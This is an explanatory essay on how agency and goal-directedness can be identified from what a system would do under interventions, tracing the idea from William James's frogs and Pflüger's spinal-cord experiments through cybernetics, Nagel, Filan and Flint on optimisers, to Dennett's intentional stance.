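# Identifying agency from counterfactual behaviour, and Dennett's account of intentional systems

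## The question and William James's blocked path

An agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal, and agency is its capacity to do so. People are agents and stones are not, but it is harder to say whether a thermostat, a homing torpedo, a wasp, a slime mould, a baby or a game-playing computer program is one. Each of these often reaches a state that looks like a goal, but that is not enough to show agency, since a dropped stone reliably reaches the ground and nobody supposes it was trying to. Many philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists have therefore settled on the same kind of test, which is whether the thing would still head for the goal if its path were blocked, its reward moved or the effects of its actions changed.

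A system's counterfactual behaviour is what it would do in circumstances other than the actual ones. Passive observation, which means recording what a system does without changing anything, shows only its behaviour in the actual circumstances. An experimenter can reveal some of the counterfactual behaviour through an intervention, which is a change to the situation, and hopes to learn from it how far the behaviour is goal-directed. Behaviour is goal-directed to the degree that it occurs because it tends to bring about a certain outcome. A stone does not fall because falling tends to bring it to the ground, since it would fall just as readily down a bottomless shaft. Philosophers dispute whether an agent needs more than goal-directedness. Some also require consciousness, while the American philosopher Daniel Dennett required only that one could reliably and richly predict the thing's behaviour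 by treating it as rational.

### Filings, bubbles, Romeo and a frog

The American psychologist and philosopher William James described a version of the test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it, which a poetic observer might attribute to love. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card for as long as it stays there and never travel round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her.

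James's other pair of cases is closer to a real experiment. Air bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If someone inverts a jar full of water over them, they stay under its closed end, although moving down a short way to the rim would free them. A frog that needs air also goes straight up from the bottom of the pail. Under the inverted jar, it bumps against the glass, explores, swims back down, and comes out around the rim.

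In open water, the frog and the bubbles both rise in a straight line. Even then they differ in what each would do under a jar, but the difference shows only when the jar is there. James wrote that the filings' path is fixed, and whether it leads to the end depends on accident, whereas Romeo's end stays the same and his path "may be modified indefinitely". More generally, changing the conditions changes the outcome for inanimate matter, but for an intelligent agent it changes the activity and leaves the outcome the same. James adopted this pursuit of ends by a choice of means as his "mark and criterion" of mentality, and used it to decide which actions belonged in a book on psychology.

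Usefulness alone did not meet James's standard. Digestion is useful to the animal and growth to the plant, but most people attribute both to automatic mechanism. James was impressed that the useful result was still reached when the route to it changed. "Indefinitely" is an overstatement, though, because no frog gets out of every container and Romeo cannot climb every wall. Systems differ in degree, and it is more sensible to ask how wide a range of obstacles each can get around.

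### The headless frog

James took the frog under the jar from a dispute among physiologists that had begun in 1853, when the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated animals. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, by the philosopher Alexander Klein (2016), describes the most famous of these experiments as laboratory manuals later taught it. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain, leaves the spinal cord whole, and hangs the animal from a hook. The experimenter then touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid and notes which foot it uses to wipe the acid away. After rinsing the frog and waiting five minutes, the experimenter cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. Typically the frog then wipes with another foot or rubs the thigh against a surface within reach.

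In James's retelling, Pflüger and his English ally George Henry Lewes argued from this result roughly as follows. If the acid sets off the right leg as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun, then amputation should leave the stump waving in the air and the left leg still, because pulling the trigger for an empty barrel does not fire the other one. But if the frog moved its leg to get rid of the acid, it is only natural that it should try something else when the easiest means fails.

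The actual results only partly support that argument. James noted that some frogs do wave the stump in the air. He later described a sequence in which the frog first moves the stump uselessly, then in many cases pauses, "as if for deliberation", and then quickly moves the other foot to the spot. So the switch does occur, though not in every frog, and it follows the useless movements that the shotgun picture predicts.

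Another German physiologist, Friedrich Goltz, removed only the cerebral hemispheres from his frogs, and with more of their brains intact they could do more. When such a frog rose through water and met an inverted glass bell, it would often go down again and escape under the rim, as an intact frog does. Goltz also sewed up one leg of a brainless frog and laid the animal on its back. It still turned over, although it had to use quite different movements to do so. Klein recounts that a frog without hemispheres will hop towards the light of a window if someone irritates its hind legs, going round a barrier on the way. When Goltz moved the barrier to block the first path, the frog took another.

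Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the spinal cord is itself a seat of sensation or will, and Goltz ascribed intelligence to the parts of the brain that remained. James declined to say whether either conclusion followed. He said he cited the arguments only to show that all these writers relied on the same principle. Yet a few pages later, in his second chapter, he described the animals as machines, though they satisfy the criterion of mind in his first. He compared the wiping frog to a jumping-jack whose legs twitch at each pull of the string. He called the frog without hemispheres "an extremely complex machine". It steers round obstacles, but it hardly moves unless something prompts it, and it lets a fly crawl over its nose without snapping.

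### What the test is a test of

James could write both chapters because the dispute had mixed several questions together. One is what agency is, which calls for a definition. Perhaps agency is only reaching the same end by varied means, or perhaps it requires an inner idea of the end, such as James supposed Romeo had.

What agency is and what counts as evidence of it are separate questions. Klein illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. A card in a library catalogue is a good sign that the book is on the shelf, but sometimes a reader has borrowed the book and the card is still there. A detour may likewise be a sign of agency rather than agency itself. In that case, a system that isn't an agent could take a detour by luck or because of some trick of construction, and a real agent could fail to take one because it was too weak or too slow, or because the jar had no way out. Some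 views connect the two questions more closely, and one recent causal definition makes the response to changed circumstances part of what it means to be an agent.

Even when both of these are settled, we still have to work out which goal the agent is pursuing. James assumed that his frog wanted air, but it might have wanted to reach the surface or the light above the pail, or just to get away from the glass. All of these goals predict that the frog would swim down and out. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make them predict different behaviour, for instance by lighting the pail from below.

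### Two mice and a piece of cheese

A small calculation shows why an intervention can succeed where watching fails. In this example, a mouse starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm, and it is one of two kinds. Mouse A turns right out of habit, with probability 0.9 wherever the cheese is. Mouse B turns towards the cheese with probability 0.9.

| | Mouse A turns left | Mouse B turns left |
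|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cheese on the left | 0.1 | 0.9 |

As long as the cheese is always on the right, the two mice have the same probability of turning right on every run. A record of ten runs in which the mouse turned right every time except the fourth, for example, has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, for both A and B. Any other record is also equally probable for both mice, however long or accurate it is. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only when it is more probable under one than the other, so an observer who began by thinking the two kinds of mouse equally likely will still think so after a thousand runs.

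When the cheese is moved to the left, the mouse turns left with probability 0.1 if it is A and 0.9 if it is B, so each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of B by 9. (A right turn would divide them by 9.) Three left turns in a row multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. An observer who started at even odds should then be more than 99.8 per cent sure that the mouse is B. Someone who had thought A a thousand times likelier would still lean slightly towards A, at 1,000 to 729, but one more left turn would make the odds 6,561 to 1,000 in favour of B.

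An onlooker could have learned just as much if the cheese had turned up on the left by chance, provided that nothing else changed with it. But if the cheese is on the left only on days when a door on that side is open, a mouse that likes the draught will look like a mouse that likes cheese. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by intervening to move the cheese while leaving the door as it is.

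A factor of 729 in favour of B over A also doesn't mean that the mouse is after cheese. A third mouse, which follows the smell of cheese even to an empty plate, gives exactly the same predictions as B in this maze, because the smell moves with the cheese. The three left turns favour both over A but don't change the odds between them. Telling those two apart requires a new intervention, such as sealing the cheese in a jar and putting the smell in the other arm. This kind of test can only distinguish between hypotheses that someone has thought to compare.

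### Passing the test without consciousness

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the mouse feels anything. Pflüger and Lewes thought they had established more with their frogs, and Lewes argued for this with a dilemma, which Klein reconstructs. Lewes was confident that he could produce any outward sign of sensation and will in a frog without a brain. So, he argued, either the headless frog has sensation and will, or there is no reason to credit the intact animal with them.

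The German philosopher Rudolph Lotze suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements before the operation and was now merely repeating them. This does not explain what happens when an experimenter lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it. The frog raises its other leg into the same odd position and wipes, a movement it is unlikely to have practised. But a movement can be new without being the work of a mind. For *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, the neuroscientists Giszter, McIntyre and Bizzi (1989) filmed frogs with severed spinal cords wiping irritants from their backs. Many different leg movements would have removed the irritant. The frogs placed the foot further forward or back in direct proportion to the irritant's position, and Giszter and his colleagues suggest that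 the computation behind this may be simple. A rule of that sort also covers places on the skin that no irritant has touched before. It does not explain the switch to the other foot after an amputation, which they did not study, but it does show that a nervous system can produce some of its varying means with a simple rule.

The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted that the frogs behaved purposively but drew the opposite conclusion to Lewes's. In 1874 he argued that consciousness accompanies the workings of the body as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive, without influencing the machinery, and that this is true of people too. James saw that neither side could win by reasoning from frogs to humans or the reverse. One can "level up" and credit the spinal cord with a dim consciousness because the brain has a bright one, or "level down" and treat the brain as a larger bundle of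 reflexes. James himself believed that consciousness helps animals to pursue their ends, but he argued for this on other grounds, such as that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate and faintest in habitual action. Klein agrees that no experiment could have settled the matter, because each side interpreted the same results according to its prior view of what behaviour can reveal. Physiologists eventually sided with Huxley because research into reflexes was going well.

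More recent work suggests that the spinal cord is more capable than it had seemed, but has not revived Pflüger's conclusion. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on rats whose spinal cords had been cut in the upper back. One group received a shock to a hind leg whenever that leg was extended, and these rats held the leg bent for longer and longer. Each rat in a second group received shocks at the same moments as a partner in the first, regardless of its own leg's position, and showed no such change. The spinal cords of the first group had therefore picked up the relation between leg position and shock.

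In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, the animal welfare scientists Mason and Lavery (2022) count learning of this kind among the responses that should not persuade anyone that an animal is sentient, by which they mean capable of felt emotions such as pain. Part of their case would not have persuaded Lewes, because it assumes that a spinal cord cut off from its brain feels nothing, which is what he disputed. Their human evidence is harder for him to answer. People with blindsight, who have lost their sight through damage to the visual cortex, can still avoid walking into obstacles they report being unable to see. These reports are fallible, as Mason and Lavery admit, and may sometimes miss a faint awareness. But if the reports are even roughly right, a person can steer round an obstacle without any experience of seeing it, so a frog's ability to get round a barrier doesn't prove that it has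 such an experience.

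## Homing torpedoes, marbles in bowls and the definition of goal-seeking

A detour might help to define goal-seeking even if it proves nothing about experience, provided that the definition leaves experience out. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to write such a definition during the Second World War. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an account of how the three men's paper came about, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the difference between the actual state of affairs and an intended one.

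### A torpedo that corrects its course

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in space or time to something else. They conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague. Their more precise notion was behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining distance between the object and its goal determines what the object does next.

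Their example of a machine with a built-in purpose was a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. One kind steers toward the noise of a ship using a microphone on each side. When the ship is to the left, the left microphone picks up more sound, and the difference between the two turns the rudder to the left. As the torpedo turns toward the ship, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the ship changes course, the difference returns and the torpedo turns again.

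Suppose the torpedo points 20 degrees away from the ship, and every second it turns towards the ship by k times the remaining error. Each second, the error is multiplied by (1 − k). With k = 0.5, it falls from 20 degrees to 10, then 5, then 2.5. With k = 2.5, the torpedo turns 50 degrees when it needed to turn 20, so it ends up 30 degrees off on the other side, and its next errors are 45 and 67.5 degrees. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that misses its goal because its swings grow in this way. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

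A clock has no purpose in this sense. Its maker had one, but its hands are not moving towards a final position. A snake striking at a frog is a harder case, because the strike, once begun, is probably too fast for new information about the frog to reach the muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed it as purposeful behaviour without feedback, though they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, which for the snake is before the strike. A disturbance is therefore a fair test of goal-seeking only if it comes while the system can still respond. An experimenter who moved the frog after the strike had begun would see the snake miss, and might wrongly conclude that it was not after the frog.

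### From feedback to persistence and plasticity

Negative feedback is one mechanism for reaching a goal, and there may be others. Over the next two decades, several writers tried to define goal-seeking by what a system would do under changed conditions, regardless of its mechanism. In 1950 the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a relation he called directive correlation, which an anti-aircraft gun can illustrate. The aircraft's current position, c, affects both where it will be when the shell arrives, e, and where the gun points, r. The shell hits only if r is the right aim for e. The gun's aim is directively correlated with the aircraft's path, with a hit as the goal, if r would have been the right aim for e at every value of c within some range.

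A gun jammed in one position may still bring down an aircraft that happens to cross its line of fire. But if the aircraft had been a hundred metres to the left, the gun would have pointed the same way and missed. As the philosopher Matthew Tugby notes in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), Sommerhoff's definition is about counterfactuals like this, not just what actually happens.

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1953) called a system's behaviour plastic if the system would reach a given goal in more than one set of circumstances, and more plastic the wider the range of those circumstances. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961) used two conditions, which Tugby sets out in his book *Teleology* (2024). Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system compensates, within limits,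 for disturbances that would otherwise have kept it from the goal.

Nagel also gave a more formal version, in which each part of the system that affects whether it is in the goal state, G, has a variable for its condition. Some changes in one variable would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if, for some range of such changes, the other parts also change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates this with mammals' blood, which is about 90 per cent water. A long drink would raise that share if nothing else changed, but the kidneys then take more water out of the blood and the muscles release less into it.

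Nagel added that the variables must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible, at a given moment, with any value of the others. Without this condition, pendulums and marbles in bowls would count as goal-seeking.

### The marble and the thermostat

If you let go of a marble anywhere on the side of a bowl, it ends up at the bottom, and if you flick it up the side it rolls back. A thermostat similarly brings a room to 20 degrees from 12 or from 17, and if someone opens a window it keeps the boiler on for longer.

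| Nagel's condition | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat with boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Met: it reaches the bottom from many starting points | Met: it reaches 20 degrees from many starting temperatures |
| Persistence | Met: it rolls back after a push | Met: the boiler makes up for an open window |
| Independence | Not met, according to Nagel: the laws of physics tie the pull back to the displacement | Met: without the wiring, the boiler could be on or off at any temperature |

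Independence is the only condition that separates the two. The American philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), had already raised the pendulum as a counterexample to Rosenblueth and his colleagues, since it too comes back to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel answered that physics alone makes a pendulum return, whereas a boiler responds to a cold room only because its parts are specially arranged.

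Bedau replied that the bowl is a special arrangement too. If someone smashes it, pushing the marble no longer produces a matching pull towards its old resting place, just as cutting the thermostat's wires stops the boiler from responding to the cold. He also found problems with several other repairs to the definition. Requiring two independent forces that restore the goal state isn't enough, because a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two such forces but no goal. Requiring the forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood. Bedau also argued that complexity isn't enough, since a pendulum on a rubber band whose length depended on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge would still have no goal.

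Bedau's own proposal is that the marble has no goal because its behaviour benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move in the same way, but its movements would serve the animal's goal of staying upright. If Bedau is right, pushing the marble could never show whether it is part of something goal-directed, because it responds to every push in the same way whether or not anyone benefits. But his proposal oddly implies that a torpedo chasing a drifting wreck has no goal, because the chase benefits nobody. The torpedo follows the wreck as closely as it would follow a warship. Bedau could reply that torpedoes usually benefit the people who launch them, but then this torpedo's goal would depend on what other torpedoes do.

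A simpler option, which Tugby raises in *Teleology*, is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. Nagel worried that if nearly every process counted as goal-directed, the concept would distinguish nothing. But he also held that a system is more goal-directed the wider the range of changes it can compensate for, and such a scale can distinguish systems even if few score zero. The marble scores low because a ridge of clay across the side of the bowl stops it for good, as the card stopped James's filings. The thermostat scores higher because it compensates for frosts and open windows, although a candle under its sensor will keep the boiler off while the room freezes.

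The candle also shows that the thermostat holds the temperature at its sensor steady, whatever its owner wants it to do. By this definition, a thermostat stuck at 30 degrees is seeking 30 degrees. Bedau objects that this gives a faulty system the wrong goal, but it is a fair description of what the thermostat does. We can learn what a thermostat is steering towards from how it responds to disturbance, but we need other evidence to learn what it is for.

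### A city of gold and a cat at a mousehole

An explorer can spend years looking for a city of gold that does not exist. This is a problem for the 1943 account, on which purposeful behaviour is guided by signals from the goal, because the city cannot send any. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised objections like this in 1959. Braithwaite's version does not need signals, only behaviour that ends in the goal. But Scheffler objected that it identifies the goal from the conditions under which similar behaviour succeeded in the past. Since nobody has ever found the city, it cannot be identified as the explorer's goal in this way.

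If the definition doesn't require the behaviour ever to succeed, the behaviour has too many possible goals. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is just as consistent with the goal of catching a bird.

We can't tell what the cat is waiting for just by asking what it would do if a mouse came out. It would presumably chase the mouse, but as Scheffler pointed out, it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it was not crouching there for cream. Tugby gives an example in which the test fails in the opposite way. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it some salmon at the moment the mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. We could exclude such cases by saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something got in the way, but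 we can't list everything that might get in the way. If the phrase covers whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is true of any cat or any stone.

Another reply is that something is a system's goal because the system has an inner representation of it. This works for the explorer, who may have a map, but it is hard to see what would count as such a representation in a simple machine. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of certain systems, and that facts about what they would do follow from it. Those facts would then be signs of a goal rather than what makes it a goal.

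Symptoms may be all that an experimenter needs, and Scheffler's cat looks less puzzling if we ask a different counterfactual question. We can learn what the cat likes by asking what it would chase if given the chance, but to find out why it is crouching, we should ask what would make it stop. If someone filled the hole with plaster while the cat watched, a cat waiting for a mouse would have reason to leave, but its chances of getting cream would be unchanged. We can test the explorer in the same way, by proving to him that his map is a forgery. Neither test requires the goal to exist, because both work by changing what the searcher has reason to expect. However, both rely on expectations, which Nagel and Braithwaite had tried to keep out of their definitions.

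### Fields, bottle caps and basins

The biologist Daniel McShea (2012), later joined by the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, explained persistence and plasticity by something outside the system. On their account, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it. A bacterium swims through a cloud of sugar that gets denser towards its source, and a torpedo travels through the sound that a ship spreads in the water. The field extends well beyond the thing, so a thing pushed off course is usually still within the field, which directs it back.

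Field theory also suggests that an experimenter should manipulate the field. If a ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable, the loudest sound no longer comes from the ship. A torpedo that goes for the noisemaker was following the sound, like the mouse that followed the smell of cheese to an empty plate. The theory has more trouble with the explorer, since a city that doesn't exist can't produce a field. McShea has argued that a person's wants direct particular thoughts and movements much as an outer field directs a bacterium, but wants are very different from fields of sugar or sound.

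Some definitions used in AI research instead count a system as optimising a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), objected that a bottle cap passes this test for the amount of water in the bottle. Without the cap, the water would spill or evaporate, but the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in. By the same test, Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, because without a liver he would be dead and earn nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is trying to make money.

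Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the comparison also fails in the other direction, because something can be an optimiser even if its goal would be achieved just as well without it. For example, a gardener might water a plant every evening while a neighbour stands ready to do it if she doesn't. The plant would be just as healthy without her, but keeping it healthy is still her goal.

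Removing something shows whether it affects the outcome, but not whether it would counteract a change. If a drop of water gets out of the bottle, the cap does nothing to bring it back. In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint based a definition on what a system would do if something changed. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin, into a smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The bottle cap does not meet this definition because the water stays where it is rather than moving from a wider set of states into a smaller one.

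One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess, x, to reduce (x² − 2)². If each adjustment is 0.05 times the slope of that function, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393. If someone then changes the guess in the computer's memory to 1.7, the next two guesses are 1.397 and 1.411, as the program again approaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Billiard balls are not an optimising system either, since moving one during play will usually change where they all come to rest.

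Flint accepted that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one. If a robot lifts the ball over any barrier, the ball and robot together can overcome more kinds of disturbance and so optimise more strongly. He also asked how easily one could give a system a new target. Turning a thermostat's dial makes the same boiler and wiring bring the room to a new temperature, whereas no comparably small change would send a marble to a different resting place. This test separates thermostats from marbles better than Nagel's independence condition does.

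Even so, Flint's definition includes some unlikely systems. A metal bar with hot and cold patches moves towards an even temperature from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone heats one end. Filan thought a good definition would have to refer to a system's inner workings. He worried about programs that optimise without their makers' knowledge, and wanted to be able to detect such programs from their code before anyone ran them.

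### Goals of one's own

A person chose the thermostat's setting of 20 degrees, and the thermostat loses nothing if the room freezes. According to an old tradition in the philosophy of biology, the goal is therefore not really the thermostat's. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, trace this tradition back to Aristotle and Kant and defend a modern form of it. A living thing uses energy it takes in to produce its own parts, and it falls apart if it stops. Its heart ought to pump because the other organs depend on it, just as it depends on them. The heart can therefore fail by this standard, whatever any observer wants from it.

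López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, similarly argue that returning to a preferred state is too weak a test of goal-directedness. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but a cell's standards come from its own organisation, while a thermostat's come from its user. They define goal-directedness as the maintenance of a system's own viability. They reserve "agency" for systems that also anticipate possible futures, through an ability that arises within the system itself, and adjust their interactions with the environment accordingly. They don't claim that this neatly separates organisms from every possible machine. They treat internal purpose as one dimension among several and want attributions of agency to be falsifiable by experiment.

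A torpedo that reaches its goal blows itself up, so the goal can hardly be self-maintenance. Those who tie goals to self-maintenance can reply that the goal belongs to the navy that launched the torpedo. That reply is harder to make about a prisoner on hunger strike or a bee that dies after stinging an intruder, because both are living things acting against their own survival. Barandiaran and Rama offer a partial answer. They think that habits, like bodies, maintain themselves, because each repetition strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support the habit. A complex web of habits can have its own conditions for survival, separate from the body's. By this reasoning, the prisoner may be maintaining a way of life while harming the body. But counting more kinds of self-maintenance makes it harder to find a goal that would refute the view.

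The view also calls for different experiments. A torpedo and a shark chasing a seal will both turn to follow a moving target, so to tell them apart one would have to see whether the system repairs damage to itself and whether the chase depends on its own needs. Barandiaran and Rama also require more of goal-directed behaviour than a change of course. The system must start the action in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way, and end it for a reason connected with the goal, such as success or a coherent decision to give up. A shark may break off a chase it is losing, but a simple homing torpedo carries on until its fuel runs out, even if it has no chance of catching the ship.

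## Dennett's thermostat and chess computer

Nagel, Flint and the defenders of self-maintenance all looked for a feature of a system that would make it goal-directed. Daniel Dennett started instead from the person trying to predict the system. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked when it is useful to assume that something has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour can be usefully predicted this way. Philosophers call any state that is about something "intentional", as a belief can be about the weather, so the word covers much more than acting on purpose.

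### Three ways to predict one computer

Dennett's main example is a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. Suppose the opponent has just attacked the computer's queen with a pawn.

She could take the physical stance and predict the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the electric currents from the keys she pressed, through all the circuits, to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something obvious has gone wrong, such as when they predict that it won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

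From the design stance, she would ignore the machine's materials and assume it will work as designed. Suppose its program lists every legal move, looks two moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces left on the board and picks the move with the best total. If she has a copy of the program, she can do the same sums on paper and find the same move.

The intentional stance lets her ignore the program as well. She assumes that the computer wants to win and has information about where the pieces are, and she works out the most reasonable move in that position. A good player would not give up a queen for a pawn, so she predicts that the queen will move out of danger. In 1971 this was the only practical way to predict what the best chess programs would do, because they had become too complex even for their designers to follow step by step.

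Each stance makes prediction easier by assuming more. Predictions from the design stance fail if a part breaks, and predictions from the intentional stance also fail if the design is poor. For example, a chess program that looks only two moves ahead will fall into a trap four moves deep. Someone could predict this from a copy of the program, but not from the assumption that it plays good chess.

### What a system ought to believe and want

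Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behaviour. An observer first decides to treat a thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the observer predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

More specific rules follow from these. A system ought to believe the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Someone in a room could easily learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but we don't credit them with a belief about it because they have no reason to care. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar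 and that he seems to see a snake. We attribute basic desires for survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and the like, then add desires for whatever the system believes to be good for it or a means to its other ends. We begin by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate when the system falls short.

With these rules, anyone can predict what a mouse will do if it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without knowing how the mouse was brought up or how its brain works. Dennett thought we could predict the behaviour of creatures on another planet in the same way, even if they looked nothing like us, provided natural selection had shaped them. Once we knew what helped and harmed them, we could work out what they ought to want and notice.

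We have to work out beliefs and desires together, which threatens to make the procedure circular. If a man is standing under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett's answer was that people generally believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances, which gives us a starting point. Changing the circumstances can also help. If the man is only sheltering, he should leave when the rain stops, but if he is also waiting for a friend, he should stay.

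Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this procedure. He held that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense, and that to believe it is raining is just to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

### Clams, apple trees, lightning and a lectern

This definition counts some surprising things as believers. A clam that believes there is danger nearby will keep its shell closed until convinced the danger has passed. In places with late spring storms, a gardener should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, since apple trees want to blossom in spring. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, so the way to protect an underground water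 pump is to make a better path more obvious to the lightning.

Dennett accepted that some of these descriptions are only metaphors, but he thought that trying to separate the real believers from the rest would be either endless or arbitrary. He preferred to start from the fact that the strategy works at least a little in every case. The electrician's advice about lightning is sound, for example, even if we can predict very little else about lightning this way.

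A more serious problem is that everything might count as an intentional system, even the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. If it were rational, it would stay put, which is what it does. Dennett replied that the stance does not help us predict what the lectern will do, because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

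The difference is clearer when someone intervenes. If someone installs a better conductor, the lightning tends to strike there instead, as the electrician predicted. If someone pushes the lectern into a corner, it does not return to the centre of the world. We could say that it now believes the corner is the centre, but we would have to revise its beliefs every time someone moved it, and we could never use them to predict anything.

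Dennett himself raised another objection to his reply about the lectern. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to think about what it wants, but someone less mechanically minded may find doing so helpful. He thought it would be intolerable if the thermostat were a believer for that person but not for the engineer. He answered that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

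### A thermostat with more ways to act

Dennett pointed out that a simple thermostat has no concept of a room or of heat, so even crediting it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, is too generous. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. The mechanism doesn't determine whether F means "warm", "full" or "fast".

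Dennett then imagines a more capable thermostat. It has an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It knows enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. This thermostat can reach the same belief-like state in several ways, and that state can lead to several different actions.

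This richer thermostat would be useless for controlling a water tank, because nobody in the tank would be shivering and buying fuel would not raise the water level. As we add more connections, F could mean fewer and fewer other things, until we can't think of anywhere else the device would work. Dennett said that at this point it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. If we put such a system somewhere new, it would also tend to register the change and adjust, whereas the simple thermostat works the same way whether it is controlling temperature or speed. So we find out how specific a system's beliefs are by asking what would happen if we connected it to something else.

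Dennett thought that there was no single point at which a thermostat begins to represent the world, and that a person differs from a thermostat only in degree, though enormously. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy defended calling something as simple as a thermostat intentional. He compared it to including 1 or 2 in the number system. He argued that the number 1 is not very interesting by itself, but a theory of numbers that left it out to satisfy sceptics would be worse.

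### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that some Martians might find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. By predicting the movement of every particle on Wall Street, they could predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance without attributing beliefs to anyone. It seems to follow that we are believers only to observers as limited as we are.

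Dennett replied that the Martians would still be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They have missed a real pattern if they don't see that the market would have gone on in the same way if he had dialled with another finger or used different words, or if another broker had placed the order.

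That pattern depends on counterfactuals. Only one set of finger movements took place, and the Martians couldn't tell from a record of it that others would have had the same effect. They could presumably find those others by calculating what would have followed from each alternative. But even with an immense list of movements that lead to the same result, they wouldn't know what the movements had in common, which is that each is a way of ordering 500 shares.

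In another of Dennett's stories, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner takes a telephone call from her husband. He is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle in a bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The Earthling can skip these calculations because he expects the driver to cope with whatever happens on the way. If the usual road had been closed, he would still have predicted the car's arrival, just as James would have predicted that Romeo would get past the wall.

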